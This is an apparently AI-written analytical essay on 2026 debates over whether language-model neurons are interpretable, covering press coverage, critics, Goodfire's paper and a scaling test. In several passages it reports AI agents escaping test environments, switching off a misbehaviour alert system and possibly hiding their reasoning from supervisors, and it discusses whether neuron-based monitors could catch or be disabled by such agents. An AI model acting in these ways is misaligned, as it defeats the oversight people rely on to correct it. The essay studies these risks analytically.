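On the other hand, ten steps may be far too few. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token for its predictions to stay almost unchanged, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 286,000. Many of them may do routine work that doesn't affect a given decision, but a full explanation of what the model does on a token has to account for them all.

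### The picture the public gets

Hilton's complaint about the public is easier to assess than his percentage. According to the summary of *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026), an article on the technology site Futurism, the essay argues that we can "precisely map" how AI models "think". The headline of 高's Leiphone article says that 99% of neurons are clearly visible. In the essay, the figure of 99 to 100% refers to the last layer of one retrained image classifier.

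Cammarata did not write those headlines. MIT Technology Review interviewed him the day after the post drew wide attention, and according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, he said the news has limits and is not a full solution. In the essay, he also warns readers against relying too heavily on any single score. But its subtitle is "We can now understand most neurons in models up to trillions of parameters", and a reader could easily take that to mean that we now understand most of what such models do. The title, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is unqualified. Hilton has a point, even though the essay's text is more careful than much of what people wrote about it.

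The misunderstanding could do harm because people want to use interpretability for oversight. An executive or regulator who believed that researchers could already read models might rely on a check that nobody yet knows how to carry out. 商傳媒 reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned a month before the essay that AI agents can now hide their reasoning and might deceive their human supervisors unnoticed. The outlet suggests that Cammarata's work, if confirmed, might offer a new way to deal with this.

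### Potts and the word "hunch"

Chris Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, told MIT Technology Review that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Media Monitor*. Potts has defended interpretability against skeptics, so he is probably not dismissing the field as a whole. He has also criticized its methods, however, including those of his own side.

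The oddest evidence for this is a song by Potts. His students Aryaman Arora and Zhengxuan Wu had worked on AxBench, a paper that found that simple methods beat sparse autoencoders at steering language models. Another paper's title countered that sparse autoencoders can win after all. Arora asked online whether anyone had had a diss track written about their paper. Potts explains in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) that he wrote a verse against sparse autoencoders, joked that it was too devastating to answer, and "graciously" added one against causal interpretability. In causal interpretability, researchers change something inside a network and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. The second verse mocks distributed alignment search, a causal method that Potts helped develop, and includes the line "Believe this causal story, I'm a fool".

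A joke is limited evidence of Potts's views, but he was clearly not defending sparse autoencoders against a rival, and he probably doesn't object to neurons as such. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, whose first two authors are also Arora and Wu, made a measured case for tracing circuits through neurons months before Cammarata's essay. Compared with that paper, an informal essay with preliminary audits may well look like a hunch.

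"Hunch" seems too harsh for the part about InceptionV1, because Cammarata's retraining runs and his check of the car-and-dog circuit are experiments that other people can repeat. The word fits better where he extrapolates from those results, and from some early audits of language models, to the outlook for the whole field. He calls the essay a working hypothesis himself. Potts also spoke about three weeks before Goodfire published the technical paper, so he could not have taken its measurements into account.

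His other point, that the underlying problems are no easier, would hold even with better measurements. The summaries of his remark don't list these problems, but two obvious candidates are working out how neurons combine to produce behavior and knowing when an explanation is right rather than merely plausible. Readable neurons help with the first by giving researchers meaningful parts to start from. They help less with the second, and a clearly labeled neuron may even make it easier to come up with a convincing but wrong explanation of a circuit.

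"No easier" still looks too strong, at least for some practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out neurons in open models based on what makes them fire and what they add to the output. They used these neurons to detect harmful text and steer the models' behavior, without training a second model or collecting labeled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches but usually worse than trained classifiers, and they steered about as well as trained methods. So researchers can get some use out of individual neurons long before anyone explains a whole network, though this does not show that they are any closer to explaining one.

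### Why other researchers were enthusiastic

Other researchers were much more positive. 商傳媒 reports that Adam Majmudar of OpenAI called the essay the most optimistic finding in years, and others called it a landmark. Earlier disappointment in the field may help explain their reaction. Astral Codex Ten describes how early success in finding features in a 512-neuron model encouraged researchers and brought tens of millions of dollars into the field. By 2024 and 2025 that clarity had gone and everyone was back to "feeling confused and miserable". Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he thinks his message offers hope to AI safety researchers, who are short of optimism. Discouraged researchers might welcome good news too eagerly, but the enthusiasts also had reasons for their view.

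One advantage of neurons is that they are part of the network itself. J Bostock, replying to Africa's summary on LessWrong, noted that researchers could trace circuits in raw networks without first training a lot of transcoders. A transcoder is a second model that imitates an MLP layer using a larger set of features, which researchers hope are easier to read. The imitation is never perfect, so someone who traces a circuit through a transcoder may be explaining the imitation and missing something the original layer does. Working with the original neurons removes that source of error and the need to train a substitute.

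Another reason is labor. When Cammarata and his colleagues studied image models by hand, nobody could have gone through hundreds of thousands of neurons. If examining one neuron takes ten minutes, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 38 years to get through the 459,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. A thousand AI agents working at the same speed around the clock would finish in a little over three days. Cammarata wants researchers to "run experiments at agentic scale", and in the technical paper, Tigges and colleagues had agents write the neuron descriptions. A research program that was infeasible for people in 2020 may therefore be practical now, even if the neurons are no simpler.

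This argument works much better for labels than for whole computations, unless the important connections are sparse. At ten minutes per pair, the same thousand agents would need more than 1,900 years to examine all 102 billion pairs of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. But if only 20 incoming connections mattered for each neuron, they could examine all nine million or so in a little over two months. Cammarata and Hilton could agree on every neuron label and still disagree about whether the important connections are that sparse. Arora, Wu and colleagues found fairly small circuits for particular tasks, which gives some support to the view that they are. But Hilton wants an account of everything a model might do, so that it covers rare failures, and a circuit for one task is much less than that.

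The agents could also make mistakes or, if Pachocki's warning is right, conceal what they are doing, which is a problem when their work is meant to help oversee systems of the same kind. Researchers can reduce this problem by using checks with a measurable outcome. In Cammarata's blind test of neuron descriptions, for example, they can measure whether the neuron fires. ARC's standard suggests a similar test for larger explanations. Researchers could ask the agents to predict from a network's internals how often it will produce some rare output, then run a very large number of inputs and count. For outputs too rare to count this way, they would first have to show that the method works on outputs they can count.

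## How the press reported it: Singularity Hub, Exame and TechCentral

Cammarata's essay lists an estimated reading time of 65 minutes. Futurism lists three minutes for its article about the essay, and TechCentral, a South African technology news site, lists four. At that length, reporters had to drop most of the essay's qualifications. They also had to say whether any of this will help people control AI, which the essay addresses only indirectly.

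On 26 October, Edd Gent of the technology site Singularity Hub linked the essay to the recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, and to the hope that networks will be easier to direct once people know how they work. The Brazilian business magazine Exame reportedly saw possible hope for managing AI's risks but cautioned that the work does not show that anyone can yet fully understand or control AI. In South Africa, van Rooyen (2026) reported on 6 November in *AI's black box may not be so black after all* that local experts call the findings unverified.

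In this coverage, the claims about neurons come from Cammarata, but the hopes about control are mostly inferences by reporters or by people who liked the essay.

### From understanding to control

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* describes a debate over whether language models are easier to understand than researchers thought, "and therefore to monitor and control". The inference from understanding to control skips several steps. Landymore, writing for Futurism on 19 October, gives more of the reasoning, which he attributes to AI leaders rather than to Cammarata. By his account, they think that if we understand how models think, we can figure out why agents go on hacking sprees, or why chatbots break their guardrails and say something dangerous, and then stop it.

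To prevent a repeat after an agent escapes its test environment, a company has to notice the escape, find the computation that led to it, change that computation without ruining the agent's ordinary work, and check that the change holds up in new situations. Readable neurons would help most with finding the computation. But in the incidents of summer 2026, the companies often didn't know what their agents were doing, so they had trouble with the first step, and a decent log of network traffic might have helped more there than a perfect map of the neurons.

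Software that monitored neurons while the agent worked could also help people notice an escape, but even Llama-3.1-8B, with its 459,000 neurons, produces about 46 billion activations over 100,000 tokens. Someone would have to choose in advance which neurons to monitor, and choosing well would require knowing which ones take part in an escape. Labeling each neuron is a start, but an escape probably involves neurons with ordinary labels, such as file paths and network addresses, that also fire during legitimate work.

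Some evidence supports the hope that Gent described. Shone and Dunlap picked individual neurons by reading them, then used those neurons to steer language models about as well as trained methods did. So understanding part of a model sometimes makes the model easier to direct. However, making a model do more of something is easier than making sure it never does something. When Anthropic's researchers turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature, they could see at once that it worked, because the model kept bringing up the bridge. If an engineer turns down a neuron to keep an agent inside its test environment, the fact that the agent hasn't escaped yet doesn't show that it never will.

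Control doesn't always require understanding, either. Developers already largely control their models by training them on examples and rewarding good behavior, without knowing what most of the neurons do. Readable neurons would be most valuable where that training fails and nobody can tell why.

Exame's caution combines two points, one about understanding AI and one about controlling it. Nobody fully understands AI, but that is a weak objection to the hope for control, because people manage many things they only partly understand. The point about control is stronger. Cammarata's audits count how many jobs a neuron pole has, and a company could accept every count and still have no measurement of how much safer its agents had become.

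### How "one main job" became mind reading

The most widely repeated figure was Cammarata's estimate that roughly 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. In a headline the next day, 16 October, DeepTech深科技 asked whether AI was about to crack AI's black box (a system whose inputs and outputs people can see, but not its workings), and said a former OpenAI researcher had found that 90% of neurons' functions can be explained.

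This looks like a fair way to shorten the claim, but it changes "have one main job" to "can be explained", which if anything understates it. Poles with two related jobs can also be explained, so on Cammarata's numbers the explained share would be 96 to 98%.

The headline also replaced poles with neurons, which has the opposite effect. If 100 neurons have 200 poles and 20 of those poles lack a single main job, then 80 to 90 neurons have a single main job at each pole, depending on how many of the 20 poles share a neuron. But a neuron's two jobs may be unrelated, so the share of neurons that do just one thing could be much lower than 80%, and the essay's figure isn't enough to determine it. Still, the headline isn't badly wrong, and the article was among the most careful of the early accounts.

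Other headlines made the reversal look bigger by making the old view sound more certain than it was. IBTimes UK introduced Cammarata on 20 October as the researcher who "helped prove" that AI was a tangled black box. Nobody had proved this, and *Zoom In* had offered only a single circuit as an example of superposition. 高, whose Leiphone headline of 16 October begins "Overturning everything!", wrote that Cammarata had overturned his own conclusion from ten years ago, but Cammarata and Olah found the circuit in *Zoom In* in 2019.

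IBTimes UK was more accurate about the new claim. It says in its summary that most neurons are readable, which is close to the essay's subtitle, and mentions in the next sentence that Neel Nanda disputes this.

Futurism shifted the subject from neurons to thinking, and its article makes stronger claims in the summary and subheading than in the body. In the body, Landymore writes that there "may be a way" to see how AI models actually think, but the one-line summary shown by search engines and social media says the essay argues that we can "precisely map" how they think. The subheading says "industry figures" called the essay a major moment in scientific history, but the body attributes those words to one researcher at OpenAI.

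The boldest version appeared in Brazil on 22 October. The title of Jornal 24 Horas' *Estudo pode ter revelado como ‘ler os pensamentos’ das IAs* (2026) means that a study may have revealed how to "read the thoughts" of AIs. Jornal 24 Horas, a local news site, was republishing an article from TecMundo, a technology outlet that appears on the site of the newspaper Estadão. TecMundo credited Business Insider, so the claim had gone through several newsrooms and a translation before it reached these readers. The title includes "may", but the article's first sentence states without qualification that the study shows it is possible to trace the logic behind the thoughts and decisions of AIs.

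| Account | Date | What readers were told | What Cammarata wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTech深科技 | 16 October | 90% of neurons' functions can be explained | Roughly 90% of neuron poles in one language model have one main job |
| 高 | 16 October | 99% of neurons are clearly visible | 99 to 100% are easily interpretable in the last layer of one retrained image classifier |
| Landymore | 19 October | We can precisely map how AI models think | A network's own mechanisms are its legible building blocks |
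| IBTimes UK | 20 October | Most neurons are readable | We can now understand most neurons |
| Jornal 24 Horas | 22 October | It is possible to trace the logic behind AIs' thoughts and decisions | The outlook for interpretability may be far better than he had feared |

Knowing what one neuron responds to is far from knowing what a model is thinking. One of Cammarata's neurons responds most strongly to Donald Trump. If it fires, a researcher learns that the text has something to do with Trump, but the model might be about to summarize one of his speeches, refuse to forge a quotation from him, or forge one. The neuron could be equally active in all three cases. To tell them apart, the researcher would have to know what other neurons were doing and how they combined, which Hilton thinks researchers have barely started to work out.

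The phrase could also mislead people who follow AI closely. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the people who oversee them read it, so "reading an AI's thoughts" already has a fairly literal meaning. Someone who knew that models may leave things out of that text could take the Brazilian headline to mean that Cammarata had found a way to recover what was missing. His method instead describes what individual neurons respond to.

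Jornal 24 Horas comes close to encouraging that reading. The article mentions a strong fear in the industry that advanced models could hide information from their creators, then says Cammarata's research makes this much less likely. But the essay changed no models, so it didn't stop any model from hiding information. Over time, the research could make hidden information less likely to stay hidden, if a company builds a check on the neurons, runs it, and has some reason to think the model can't get around it.

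The article ends by referring readers to another story, which gives a reason to worry about that last condition. In that story, OpenAI's agents switched off an alert system for bad behavior while making changes to software. An alert that relied on neurons would also be software, so agents might be able to switch it off too.

Readers were also told that understanding every stage of an AI's workings could keep it from becoming too intelligent, but it's hard to see how. A readable network can be as capable as an unreadable one. Cammarata's best example suggests that readability and capability may even go together, since the changes that made his image classifier readable were ones engineers had developed to help networks learn. People who understand a network may also find it easier to improve, which could be good or bad for safety but wouldn't limit the network's intelligence.

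### Which cautions hold up

Reporters who warned their readers gave different reasons, some better than others. The essay's informality is the easiest one to overrate. Cammarata himself uses the label "working hypothesis", and it is fair to want more than that before relying on a result, but informal publication is normal in this field. For example, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, one of the studies that drew researchers to sparse autoencoders, in its own online series.

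The essay's informality does have drawbacks. A conventional paper would normally explain how the researchers sampled the neurons and what rules the raters followed, so that others could repeat the audit. For the 90% figure, the essay leaves much of this to a footnote. The press could have passed on Cammarata's label in two words, but Jornal 24 Horas replaced it with "study", which suggests more finished work. TechCentral did better by calling it a "claim".

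The South African experts' word, "unverified", was accurate for the language-model results when van Rooyen's article came out on 6 November. Goodfire released its technical paper that same month, so it was at most a few days old then. An outside test by inneratom-ai, on 23 open models, followed on 28 November. Landymore mentions that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was among the admirers, but his approval isn't evidence that the audits would produce the same results if repeated.

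The unverified claims differ a lot in how easy they are to check. Those about image networks are the easiest, because InceptionV1 is a public model and Cammarata put his retrained version online for people to browse. Anyone with the skills can repeat his check of the car-and-dog circuit. In early November, verifying these claims mainly required time and someone willing to do the work.

The 90% figure is harder to check, mainly because it depends on the scoring rules and less because the samples are small. Suppose an outside team drew 200 poles at random from Qwen3-32B and found that 90% had one main job. The standard error would be √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points, so the true share would probably lie between 86% and 94%. That is precise enough to tell 90% from 60%. But another team could score the same 200 poles by stricter rules and get a much lower number without either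 team making a mistake. A larger sample wouldn't fix this. It would help if two teams wrote down their rules beforehand, scored the same poles separately and reported how often they agreed.

Cammarata also claimed that the outlook for interpretability may be far better than he had feared. This is a forecast, and no experiment could have verified it by November. This claim mattered most to the coverage, since most of the hope about control depends on what researchers will be able to do later.

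Landymore qualifies all of that hope by writing "That's all if Cammarata [...] is correct". The caveat is sensible, but it leaves the impression that the only doubt is whether the essay is true. The word "unverified" can have the same effect. If outside teams confirmed every figure, a reader of either article might conclude that the control problem was close to solved. But Nanda's point about understanding the whole network would still apply, and so would Exame's caution about the gap between what Cammarata found and what people hope to do with it.

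One of the jokes that Landymore quotes shows how much this distance matters. A commenter called the essay such good news that even Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI will probably kill everyone, would have to lower his "pdoom". P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe. Suppose someone's estimate is 50% if interpretability never works, and they think that interpretability would prevent a third of those catastrophes if it worked in time. Before reading the essay, they give it a 10% chance of working in time, so their overall estimate is 0.5 × (1 − 0.1/3), or 48.3%. If the essay persuades them to double that chance to 20%, their estimate falls to 46.7%.

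These numbers are invented, and someone who expected more from interpretability would change their estimate more. If they thought it would prevent nine in ten of the catastrophes, the same doubling would lower their estimate from 45.5% to 41%. Either way, a result can transform a research field's prospects while having a much smaller effect on the danger the field hopes to reduce. An enthusiastic researcher and an unmoved safety expert may therefore agree about what Cammarata found, and a reporter who quotes only one of them will mislead readers about how much has changed.

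## Goodfire's technical paper and an outside test on 23 models

On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published the companion paper to Cammarata's essay. In it, Tigges and colleagues report that a language model depends mostly on its strongest activations, that most neurons have very few jobs, and that a short description of a neuron can predict much of what it does. Eighteen days later, inneratom-ai, a pseudonymous account on LessWrong, published measurements of how many neurons each of 23 models needs. These measurements make the result on strong activations look less encouraging for anyone hoping to read a large model.

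The essay's best-known figure, Cammarata's estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main job, came from Qwen3-32B. Tigges and colleagues studied a newer model of a different design, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so they didn't recheck that figure. They report that "the majority" of that model's neurons have either a single job or one that far outweighs the rest. This claim is vaguer than 90%, but they have much more evidence for it.

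### The gate and up parts of a neuron

Both models use a kind of neuron called SwiGLU, as do many other recent language models, including the Llama family. A SwiGLU neuron reads the same input twice. The input, *x*, is the list of numbers that represents the current token at that layer. The neuron has two lists of weights, gate and up, and takes the dot product of each with *x*:

*g* = *w*<sub>gate</sub> · *x*

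*u* = *w*<sub>up</sub> · *x*

activation = SiLU(*g*) × *u*, where SiLU(*g*) = *g* / (1 + *e*<sup>−*g*</sup>)

The gate part controls how much of the up part's value gets through. SiLU(*g*) is almost equal to *g* when *g* is large and positive, which opens the gate, and almost zero when *g* is large and negative, which closes it. While the gate is open, the up part also sets the sign of the activation. The neuron then multiplies a third list of weights by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

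Four combinations of signs are possible:

| Gate *g* | Up *u* | SiLU(*g*) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.24 | −0.72 |
| −2 | −3 | −0.24 | 0.72 |

The formula helps explain why Cammarata counted the two poles of a neuron separately. With the gate wide open, the activation is roughly *g* × *u*. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, point out that a strong positive activation then requires an input aligned with the sum of the two weight lists, and a strong negative one requires an input aligned with their difference. These directions are roughly perpendicular, so there is no reason to expect the poles to share a subject. Sometimes only one pole is of much use. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the word "John", and its gate is open only when its activation is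 negative.

In the two bottom rows of the table, the gate is negative but the neuron still has a small activation, because SiLU dips to about −0.28 when *g* is near −1.3 and then returns toward zero as *g* falls further. If *u* is also negative, the activation is positive, so it belongs to the same pole as the top row even though the input is the exact opposite. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), who present *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting such neurons, found that the four sign combinations sometimes have quite different functions. An auditor who sorts activations only by sign would group some of these combinations together.

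### Switching off the weak activations

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The model has about 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. In each layer, the chosen experts contain 4,096 neurons in total. When Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations on each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by 2.9%.

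Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. If the loss starts at 2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5%, a 2.9% rise takes it to 2.058 and lowers the typical probability to 12.8%. That is a small drop for switching off more than nine in ten activations, and it fits the paper's finding that neurons have most of their influence in the top 3% and bottom 3% of their range.

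*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) offers some support. In small trained models, suppressing the gate's strongly positive values made performance worse. But models trained from the start with a gate that closes again at high values performed within about 0.1% of ordinary ones. So networks that have learned to rely on strong activations need them, but that reliance seems to depend partly on which gate they were trained with.

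However, very different changes can produce the same average increase in loss. In the example above, the loss could rise by 0.058 because every token became slightly harder to predict, or because the model gave the correct token about 330 times less probability in 1% of cases and was unaffected in the rest.

Reasoning was weak, but Tigges and colleagues restored it by bringing back what they call double-negative activations. The name fits the bottom row of the table, where gate and up are both negative. When the gate is negative, an activation can't be larger than about 0.28 times *u*, while an activation with an open gate has no such limit. A rule that keeps only the strongest activations will therefore discard most double negatives, even useful ones.

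It isn't surprising that loss gave little warning of this, because models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and one bad slip can ruin the result. Suppose the pruned model makes such a slip once in 2,000 tokens, and each slip lowers the probability as much as the bad tokens did in the last example. The average loss would rise by only about 0.15%, but a 5,000-token chain of reasoning would have an 8% chance of containing no slips.

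Other researchers have also found important information in negative values. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, they zeroed only the negative inputs to the activation function in a small set of neurons, and the model's grammar became much worse. When they zeroed the negative inputs of many more neurons of other kinds, enough to do the same overall damage to the model's predictions, its grammar stayed largely intact but it did worse on tests of other abilities.

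The double negatives are an exception to the paper's main pattern, in which the model depends most on a neuron's strongest activations and people can describe those most precisely. If reasoning also needs weak activations, the readable part of the network leaves out some of what the model uses to reason. Safety researchers care more about reasoning than about most other things a model does, so it would be useful to know whether anyone can describe the double negatives as precisely as the strong activations.

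### Sorting a neuron's work into modes

The texts that activate a neuron can be a poor guide to how many functions it has, as the "John" neuron shows. Tigges and colleagues look at its connections instead. For a given activation, they trace which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected. This part of the network around the neuron is a subcircuit. They cluster the subcircuits so that activations with similar causes and effects are grouped together. They call each cluster a mode and give it a short description.

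One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes. A reader could plausibly explain the pairing by meaning, because Colorado has tornadoes, or by spelling, because "Colorado" and "tornado" end in the same three letters. The subcircuits are better evidence, because the neurons driving the second mode should differ depending on whether it started from spelling or from weather.

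Counting modes this way weights them by their effect, so it can overlook rare ones. A neuron counts as having one dominant mode if that mode causes nearly all of its influence on the model, even if other modes appear now and then. This is sensible for describing what a neuron usually does, but a rare mode may be the only one that matters for a particular text, such as a page about tornadoes.

Clustering can also produce meaningless groups, and an AI agent can usually describe any group of texts. Tigges and colleagues therefore compared neurons with random directions. A random direction is a weighted sum of every neuron's activation, with arbitrary weights. If 320 neurons are active at similar strength, each contributes only about 1/320 of the variation in that sum, so the direction responds slightly to whatever any of them responds to. If the method found equally tidy modes in random directions,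 the tidiness would come from the method. The researchers later call neurons "atomic units of computation", which would be hard to justify if random directions had done as well.

Shabalin and Piotrowski, who were at Anthropic or in its fellowship program, had found separate evidence for this a month earlier. They studied transcoders, which imitate MLP layers and help researchers trace circuits. Transcoders aren't explicitly trained to copy individual neurons, but many of their features closely matched a single neuron in both input and output. Across 13 public transcoders, such features typically made up around half of the activity in late layers.

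They also retrained transcoders from different random starting points and checked which features reappeared. In the versions with about 256,000 features, roughly 89% of the features that matched a neuron had a close counterpart in the second run, compared with about 3% of the other features. This is good evidence that neurons are special directions in the network, and that many of the other features depend more on chance in the transcoder's training.

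Transcoders still found some things that neurons missed. When the researchers looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. Models presumably have some way of recognizing common phrases, but this test suggests that they usually don't have a separate neuron for each one.

They also compared neurons with transcoder features at different activation strengths. At the strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to tell apart by their activating texts as transcoder features were. Neurons did noticeably worse when the samples came from the whole activation range, where their activations fell into several groups, each coherent on its own. These results agree with Tigges and colleagues about strong activations and support Cammarata's warning about how much the weaker ones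 affect the count.

### Testing the descriptions

The rest of the paper's evidence concerns AI agents' descriptions of neurons. A description is useful only if someone who has never seen the neuron can use it to predict what the neuron does, so Tigges and colleagues gave the descriptions to a separate judge model and had it perform several tasks.

In the detection test, the judge predicted whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is fairly easy, because almost any description that mentions Colorado will separate passages about Colorado from random ones. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge makes errors 5% of the time in both directions. Out of 100,000 passages, the neuron fires in 100, but the judge picks out about 5,090. The description would score 95% but cover around fifty times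 as much text as the neuron responds to. Cammarata's October test was harder in this respect because its decoys had a similar meaning.

Simulation is more demanding. The judge uses the description to estimate the neuron's activation token by token in passages where it fires strongly. The researchers switch the neuron off, which worsens the model's predictions, then substitute the judge's estimates and measure how much of the damage they undo. The estimates reversed 73% of the maximum damage that could be undone. For example, if switching off a neuron raised the loss on a passage by 0.10, and at most 0.08 of that could be reversed, the estimates would lower the loss by about 0.058.

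This is the best of the tests because it measures whether the description preserves what the neuron contributes to the model's predictions. A vague description would give activations in the wrong places or at the wrong strengths, and the predictions would stay bad. But the test covers only strong activations, and the 73% is for neurons switched off individually while the rest of the network works normally.

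The mode classification test uses neurons with more than one mode, and the judge has to match activations to the right mode. The researchers don't include this score among their headline results. The test may matter more in practice than detection, because a researcher looking at an active neuron already knows it has fired and wants to know which mode is active.

Input synthesis works like the blind test in Cammarata's essay. A model wrote texts from the descriptions, and these could again activate neurons more strongly than any real text in the team's collection. It's hard to write such texts from a wrong description of what activates a neuron. But the result concerns only the strongest activations, so it is weak evidence about anything else the neuron does.

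These tests mostly deal with when a neuron fires. The *Neuron Persona Library* tests what happens when a neuron's effect is forced. For each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B, it pushed the model along that neuron's output direction, first up and then down, and asked "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. Pushing on one neuron in layer 7 made it say it was a smallpox virus. The pushes were far stronger than normal and the test used only one question, so the results aren't a guide to what the neurons usually do. They do show that people could know when a neuron fires and still be surprised by its effects.

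### The same measurement on larger and smaller models

All of the paper's sparsity figures come from one mixture-of-experts model, and such models may be easier to interpret. Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared them with dense models, which use every neuron in a layer on every token. They found that neurons inside experts were consistently less polysemantic, and the difference grew when the router picked a smaller share of the experts. Shabalin and Piotrowski saw something similar with two-word phrases. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, individual neurons matched the phrase in 20.1% of cases.

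inneratom-ai tested 17 dense models and six mixture-of-experts models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Tigges and colleagues had fixed the number of neurons and measured the loss. inneratom-ai did it the other way round, fixing the rise in loss at 2.9% and measuring what share of its neurons each model had to keep on each token.

In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share. This sounds like good news for Goodfire, but the larger models also have so many more neurons that the number they needed went up. The Gemma 3 family, made by Google, covers the widest range of sizes, and the models' published specifications are enough to work out the totals:

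| | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 27B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 62 | 3.4 |
| Neurons per layer | 2,048 | 21,504 | 10.5 |
| Total neurons | 36,864 | 1,333,248 | 36.2 |
| Share needed per token | 37.9% | 21.5% | 0.57 |
| Number needed per token | about 14,000 | about 286,600 | 20.5 |

The total rose 36-fold and the share fell by a little under half, so the number needed rose about twentyfold. Part of the increase is due to the larger model having more layers. In an average layer, the number needed rose about sixfold, from about 776 to about 4,600.

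The other families show smaller increases, from sixfold in Qwen3 down to 1.4-fold in IBM's Granite. They also cover narrower ranges of size, which makes the comparison misleading. The last column below gives the increase for each doubling of model size, assuming steady growth within each family.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Total rise | Rise per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold | 58% |
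| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold | 49% |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold | 35% |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold | 18% |

The families still differ, but much less than the total increases suggest. In every family, the number of neurons grows more slowly than model size.

The study also casts some doubt on Goodfire's 7.8%. Tigges and colleagues calculated it from the 4,096 neurons in the eight experts the router picks for each token. Every layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert with 512 neurons, which is active on every token, and they neither pruned nor counted it. With those neurons included, the pruned model was using 832 of 4,608 active neurons per layer, or about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all 4,608 together, the model needed only 12% to stay within the same loss, or about 550 per layer and roughly 22,000 over its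 40 layers.

But one could also divide by all 256 experts in each layer, including those the router didn't pick, and report that the model needs about 0.4% of its neurons. Because the percentage depends so much on what one includes, the number of neurons is a better guide. Goodfire's model needs about one-thirteenth as many neurons per token as Gemma 3 27B. The two models differ in many ways besides the use of experts, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the design.

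Some of the apparent selectivity of expert neurons may come from the router. Their strongest activations fall on only a few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens the router sends them. If a router sends mostly legal text to one expert, a neuron in that expert may seem specific to legal text because it receives little else. inneratom-ai checked this in two mixture-of-experts models by sorting the same tokens with k-means, a simple algorithm that groups similar items, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their selectivity came from the sorting. The study doesn't include this check for Goodfire's model, and the result may not hold there because the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

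The design probably exaggerates how quickly the number of neurons needed grows with model size. Larger models predict text better, so their loss is lower and an allowance of 2.9% of that loss is smaller. The allowance is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3.0, but 0.058 for a model with a loss of 2.0. The larger model therefore has to stay closer to its original predictions, which will take more neurons. The rise would be less steep if every model had the same absolute allowance, though it's unclear by how much.

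The counts are also upper limits, because choosing neurons by activation strength is crude. A weakly active neuron with large output weights can have more effect than a strongly active one with small output weights. Some of the damage may also be easy to repair. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that heavily pruned layers in Gemma 3 4B gave poor predictions, but after they trained one linear map to correct each layer's output, the pruned model predicted the original's output better than transcoders did. The surviving neurons must have held most of the information already.

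inneratom-ai asked for pushback, in particular from people at Goodfire. As of early December, Goodfire had not replied publicly. The account has also announced a labeling study that will test Cammarata's 90% directly.

### Reading a single prediction

Even with a perfect one-line description of each neuron, someone who wanted to know why Gemma 3 27B chose a single token would have about 286,600 relevant descriptions to read. At two seconds each, that would take 159 hours, or about 20 working days, compared with about one working day for the 270M model. An answer of 500 tokens would involve about 143 million activations.

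A program could easily record these numbers, since the model has to compute them anyway. Interpreting them would take a lot of compute. If each description is 20 tokens long, a language model would have to read 5.7 million tokens of descriptions to explain one token of output. Someone could do that occasionally, for a decision that really mattered, but it wouldn't be practical for everything a busy AI agent writes.

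This is too pessimistic in one way, because keeping 286,600 neurons preserves nearly everything about the model's prediction, including grammar, formatting and the small probabilities of thousands of unlikely words. Someone who wants to know why the model wrote "yes" instead of "no" can ignore whatever would have been the same in both cases. A program could also learn to ignore computation that recurs from one token to the next. Much then depends on whether a small set of neurons accounts for the choice people care about.

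Another group at Goodfire looked for such sets in November (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*). They used the dense model Llama-3.1-8B, so their work also extends somewhat beyond the single model in the companion paper. They ran ten million pieces of text through Llama, found the five neurons in each layer that most influenced each prediction, and looked for groups of neurons that often appeared together, which they call communities.

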